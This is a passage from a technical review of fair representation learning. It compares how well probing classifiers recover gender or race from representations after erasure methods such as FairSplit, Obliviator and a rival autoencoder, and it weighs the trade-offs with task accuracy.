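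On Adult, applying the HSIC penalty to predictions removed about 90% of the head's parity gap, but the protected attribute remained almost as easy to recover from the representation as before. Adversarial training made gender easier for the linear attack to recover.

The researchers trained the attacks on the same people as the encoder and tested them on new people. Attacks trained on new people might have done even better.

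### The reply from FairSplit's authors

Shkabrii and colleagues reply that FairSplit is meant to reduce the representation's dependence on S, not to remove S completely. Their theorem covers only linear heads, and the drop in the success of linear attacks is consistent with it. They add that if S were completely removed, the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

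The base-rate gap explains only a small part of the leakage, though the reply is fair as a statement of aims. As in the chest-tube example, a representation that contained only the true label would allow a balanced accuracy of ½ + |β|/2, where β is the base-rate gap. For wavy hair, β is 0.31, which gives 65.5%, but the network reached 94.8%. The corresponding figures for Adult are 59.9% and 78.5%. Real models cannot predict labels perfectly, so the label-only figures are reference points rather than limits.

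The result for MMD-B-Fair conflicts with its creators' test, in which two-layer networks stayed at about 50% on Adult at every penalty weight. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the penalty weight to give a small parity gap, applied the penalty only briefly and used a different encoder. Any of these could explain the difference, so an attack result is better evidence about one trained model than about the method used to train it.

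### Ten years of methods under attack

Cerrato and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 runs of *AutoML*, software that automatically tests different classifiers, settings and ways of preparing the data. They tested eight fair representation methods on six datasets. For each of 15 random splits of the data, they tuned the model for the task with the fairness term switched off, then retrained it with 11 values of the fairness weight. They then used AutoML to try to recover S from the second-to-last layer and measured its success on held-out people.

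The methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and fair decisions, but differed widely in how well a later classifier could predict the protected attribute S from their representations. For four methods that add random noise or restrict the representation to a few discrete values, the later classifier performed close to chance at high fairness weights. For four methods with ordinary deterministic representations, it stayed well above chance at many or all weights. On COMPAS, an adversarially trained model made fair decisions, but a later classifier could still recover S from its representation.

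They suggest that a weak head could produce this combination. When Y and S are correlated, a head that predicts Y badly also tends to make similar predictions for the groups, whatever its representation contains.

Two of the eight methods penalise MMD, and none uses HSIC or distance correlation. A later classifier performed close to chance on representations from the Variational Fair Autoencoder, which adds noise, but could still recover the attribute from those of Deep Domain Confusion, which does not. The two methods differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that noise matters. Tuning with the fairness term switched off may also have disadvantaged some methods.

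Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the pattern. If a deterministic network always gives different inputs different representations, each representation identifies its input, so Z contains exactly as much information about S as the input did, whatever the penalty. They argue that this applies whenever the activation functions are one-to-one, as sigmoid and tanh are.

The theorem also requires the layers' weights to give different people different representations. If a layer gives one of its inputs a weight of zero, people who differ only in that input get the same representation. The theorem also does not cover the common ReLU activation, because ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero. However, a ReLU version of the adversarial classifier also failed to remove the information consistently.

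The theorem also covers information that exists in principle but may be hard to recover in practice. If two groups' representations differ only in the tenth decimal place, group membership can still be determined from them, but an ordinary classifier may never detect the difference. Rounding the vectors or adding noise before release would destroy such differences, so it is worth doing before auditing the result.

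### Obliviator withstands several attacks

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on three text datasets, trying to hide gender in Bias in Bios and race in Dial-Sentiment and Dial-Mention. After each round of erasure, they trained a two-layer network from three random starts and a support vector machine with seven settings, and reported the highest of the ten accuracies.

Obliviator brought the best attack close to the majority rate on all three datasets. The best of five earlier methods remained well above it:

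| Setting | Bias in Bios | Dial-Sentiment | Dial-Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT fine-tuned for the task, task labels used in erasure | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| BERT frozen, no task labels | 8 | 9 | 12 |

The figures are percentage points above the majority rate for the best earlier method.

They also tried a five-layer network and random forests, but their original set of attacks was stronger. They checked the five-layer network's accuracy on its own training data as well. Large networks can often memorise the people they are trained on, but here training accuracy also fell almost to the majority rate. This suggests that the two groups' vectors overlap closely, though a network can also fail because it is hard to train, as happened in their one-step experiment.

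Erasure also made decisions fairer. On Dial-Mention, the demographic parity gap fell from 21.9 points to 0.6. On Bias in Bios with BERT, the typical difference in true positive rates across occupations fell from 15.7 points to 4.6.

The metric for all these attacks is plain accuracy. This could conceal some leakage on Dial-Sentiment, where 63% of the tweets belong to one group, but it matters little on Bias in Bios and Dial-Mention, where the groups are nearly equal in size.

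### What the erasure costs

Plotting task accuracy against attack accuracy after each round shows how much each further step reduces task accuracy. On both Dial datasets, Obliviator hid race with little loss of task accuracy when it could use the task labels. The loss was larger without them, because nothing indicated which information the method should keep. On Bias in Bios, the labels helped most in the final rounds, where gender and occupation are hardest to separate.

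Akbari and colleagues varied the link between race and sentiment in Dial-Sentiment to see how skewed data affect the curve. In the 80% sample, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African-American English, while the 50% sample has no link. They used representations from DeepMoji, a model trained to predict emojis, without using task labels. The table gives sentiment accuracy at each level of attack accuracy.

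| Race attack (%) | 50% sample | 60% sample | 70% sample | 80% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4 | 75.6 | 74.2 | 72.4 |
| 75 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 70.4 |
| 65 | 74.8 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 64.1 |
| 55 | 74.5 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 57.8 |

Reducing the attack's accuracy to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy by less than a point in the 50% sample and by about 14.5 points in the 80% sample. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of HSIC. A simpler explanation is that sentiment alone identifies race 80% of the time in the most skewed sample, so hiding race there also hides much of the sentiment. If this link exists only in the sample and not in the population, a more representative sample would avoid the loss.

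The results also depend on the language model. On Bias in Bios, GPT-2's representations gave a curve much like BERT's, and a small Llama model's gave a better one. With DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and task labels, Akbari and colleagues report only mild losses in occupation accuracy as erasure finished. They conclude that the loss in accuracy depends partly on how information is arranged in a model's representations, and not only on how gender and occupation are related in the world.

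### A later test by a rival method's authors

Simai and colleagues re-tested Obliviator in October 2026, using a five-layer attack network with three random starts. They compared it with their own autoencoder, which uses no task labels. The table gives occupation accuracy on Bias in Bios at roughly equal gender attack accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time.

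| Language model | Gender attack (%) | Obliviator (%) | Autoencoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| Llama | 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without task labels. The deeper attack did not overturn the claim that Obliviator can hide gender, since the attack's accuracy on its BERT representations was still within about two points of the majority rate. But hiding gender seems to reduce occupation accuracy much more than in the original paper. A classifier on DeepSeek's original representations predicts occupation with 84.8% accuracy, so even 70% is a substantial loss of about 15 points. Reducing a stronger attack to the same accuracy requires more erasure, which could explain part of the difference.

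These researchers have a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully than Obliviator, so a re-test by people with no method of their own would be more convincing. They also trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off. This is a reasonable way to show what a method can achieve, but an audit should report results for the model that people will use.

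### Distance correlation and NoPeek

Shi and colleagues did not run comparable attacks on Deep Fair Learning, their distance covariance method. *NoPeek* (2020), by Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues, is a better-known privacy application of distance correlation, but it aims to protect the raw input rather than a particular attribute. The method applies to a model split between two computers, where the first sends its intermediate vectors to the second. It penalises the distance correlation between those vectors and the raw input, to make the input harder to reconstruct.

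A representation Z can have low distance correlation with the input and still reveal S. Suppose the input is 1,000 independent coin flips, one of which is S. If Z contains only S, its distance correlation with the input is about 0.18, yet a classifier can recover S perfectly. The distance correlation rises above 0.99 if Z instead contains the other 999 flips, which carry no information about S. NoPeek's results on reconstruction are therefore not evidence that a penalty hides sex or race.

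### What could reconcile the findings

FairSplit, Obliviator and the autoencoder all reduce HSIC between Z and S, but a neural network recovers S easily from FairSplit's Z and barely at all from the other two. Several differences could explain this.

Shkabrii and colleagues looked for the smallest parity gap that kept 95% of baseline performance, while Akbari and colleagues kept erasing until their attacks failed. Applying the 95% floor to the autoencoder suggests how much the stopping rule matters. Occupation accuracy on BERT's original vectors is 80.5%, so the floor would be 76.5%. After 200 passes through the data, occupation accuracy was 76.3%, just below the floor, and the gender attack still reached 60.4%. After 500 passes, the attack had dropped to 54.7%, but occupation accuracy had also dropped, to 72.3%.

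FairSplit applied its penalty for only 100 steps on CelebA and Adult, with batches of at most 1,024 people. The autoencoder trained for 500 passes with batches of 16,384, and Obliviator used the whole training set at each step, so both could detect and remove smaller amounts of dependence. Obliviator's one-step version also left S recoverable, but separate rounds are not essential, because the autoencoder reached a low attack accuracy without them.

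Obliviator and the autoencoder normalise each vector and use the median heuristic to set the kernel bandwidth, while FairSplit's bandwidth does not adapt to the distances between people. If FairSplit's bandwidth was too wide, its kernel would mostly compare group averages. This would be consistent with the CLIP results, where linear attacks nearly failed and the network succeeded.

The text methods transform finished embeddings, while FairSplit trained an image encoder or a new network on top of image features. Gender may also be harder to separate from the task in photographs of faces than in short biographies.

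The theorem about deterministic networks does not strictly apply to Obliviator or the autoencoder. Both are deterministic, but their activation functions are not one-to-one. Their low attack accuracies show that ordinary classifiers can fail to recover the attribute without added noise. The permutation tests on the autoencoder show that some dependence can remain even when those classifiers fail.

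A direct test would be to train FairSplit's encoder with larger batches and an adaptive bandwidth until new attacks stopped getting weaker, recording task accuracy throughout. Changing one setting at a time would show which matters most.
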